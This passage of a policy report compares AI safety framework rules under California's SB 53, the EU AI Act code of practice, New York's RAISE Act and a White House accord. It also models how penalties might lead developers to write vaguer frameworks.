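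A review described as "independent" can involve anything from a few weeks with selected documents to long access to almost everything. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. The proposal comes from AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The levels would show readers how much an audit could have found.

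### What California requires

A developer can narrow or end any of these arrangements because it agreed to them voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits that choice. Its framework rules apply to developers that make the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

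The framework has to describe how the developer

- takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice
- defines thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests whether models reach them
- applies safeguards, and reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- decides when to update the framework
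- secures unreleased model weights
- identifies and responds to serious safety incidents
- makes sure that its staff carry all this out
- manages risks from internal use, including models that get round oversight.

The list specifies which subjects a framework must cover, but not how precisely the developer must address them. For example, a developer must describe its approach to thresholds, but the law does not set the thresholds or require them to be clear enough for two observers to agree on whether a model has reached one. California also gives no official the power to block a dangerous model, a power Amodei wants regulators to have.

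Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define that term. Even so, a company covered by the law that quietly softened its wording, as xAI did in 2025, would now find it hard to avoid explaining the change. But the law doesn't require the explanation to be good, and the company doesn't have to give notice before the change takes effect.

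A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

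General laws can reach further. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by saying that it tested models under strict control. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. If the state's theory succeeds, a company could be liable for reassuring statements it made outside its framework, even if it worded the framework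 itself cautiously.

### The European code

The European Union asks for more definite frameworks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers who don't sign it must show that they comply by other means.

In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise to write a framework with risk tiers for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. In the framework, signatories must also describe the safeguards each tier would need and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far.

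This closely resembles the promise Anthropic dropped in March 2025, but Anthropic's objection to shared levels doesn't apply because each danger has its own tiers. A signatory could still choose an easy measure or describe the next safeguards very generally, but it can't leave the next tier blank.

Signatories must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, including any departures from them and the reasons. Each update needs a changelog explaining what changed and why. The European Commission's AI Office gets the unredacted text within five business days of the company confirming it, while the public may see only a summary. Californians can read more of a developer's promises, but European officials can more easily check whether the public version omits something important.

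The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models. A developer is excused if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, so they still make the initial decision themselves.

If a developer departed from its framework, the departure would be evidence against it, but the Commission would still have to show that the developer had broken its duties under the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

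### New York, Illinois and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to rewrite it largely on California's model. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits, which matter because a state attorney general does not routinely see what happens inside a company.

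The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC. A company that signs can still choose the auditor, the questions the auditor examines and how much access the auditor gets, and the accord sets no penalty for choosing badly.

A weak promise can also displace a stronger one. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its new assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. The four assessments look like compliance with the accord, but they fall well short of that pledge.

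### Whether penalties reward vague wording

SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to adopt a framework, but they can decide how definite to make it. If a developer can be fined for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break.

Let b be what a developer gains from a clear rule, such as better planning and more trust. Let F be the penalty for a breach, x the chance of incurring it under a clear rule, and y the chance under a vague one. The clear rule is better for the developer if

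b > (x − y) × F

With invented values of b = 1, x = 20% and y = 2%, a penalty of 1 makes the right side 0.18, so the developer writes the clear rule. A penalty of 10 makes it 1.8, so the developer writes the vague one. Raising the penalty for breaches can therefore produce worse frameworks. But if vague wording itself carries a 15% chance of a penalty of 10, the left side rises by 1.5 to 2.5, and the developer writes the clear rule even when the penalty for breaches is 10.

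California's fines are probably too small to give developers much reason to write vaguely. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue. The embarrassment of losing a case could hurt more, and vague wording makes that easier to avoid too. The European fines are much larger. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a 3% fine is €1.5 billion. Europe therefore has more need of a rule against vagueness, and its requirement for measurable tiers partly provides one.

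The history so far is weak evidence that legal penalties discourage companies from making firm promises. xAI loosened its wording in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53, and Karnofsky began arguing for a new policy at Anthropic in February of that year. Companies evidently have other reasons to avoid firm promises, though penalties could still add to them.

Companies can also limit their legal exposure by keeping their safety policy separate from the document the law requires them to follow. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and it says elsewhere that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures. This separation lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, but it also means that the document people read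 and quote may not be the one the company must obey. Anthropic could reduce the confusion by marking which promises in its policy also appear in the legally binding document. The law still applies to the policy, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also covers statements made outside the compliance framework.

Rules about what a framework must cover reduce vagueness only if they require specific answers. California's list of required contents would stop a developer from leaving out internal use, but not from writing that it "considers internal risks as appropriate". Audits have a similar weakness, because a developer that has promised to consider a safeguard passes once the auditor confirms that somebody considered it. Legislators could fix this by requiring auditors to list every clause too vague to test, and requiring the developer to rewrite each one or explain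 why it can't.

If the law forced developers to be precise about everything, some thresholds would be precise but wrong. Legislators can safely be strict about matters that need no new science, such as who decides, by what date, on what evidence and with how much notice of a change. For thresholds that nobody can yet measure well, they could require a provisional figure and a date for reviewing it. They could also set lower penalties for breaches that developers promptly report themselves, which would make it less risky for developers to write clear rules. Because California's penalties depend on severity, its attorney general may already be able to seek lower penalties in such cases.
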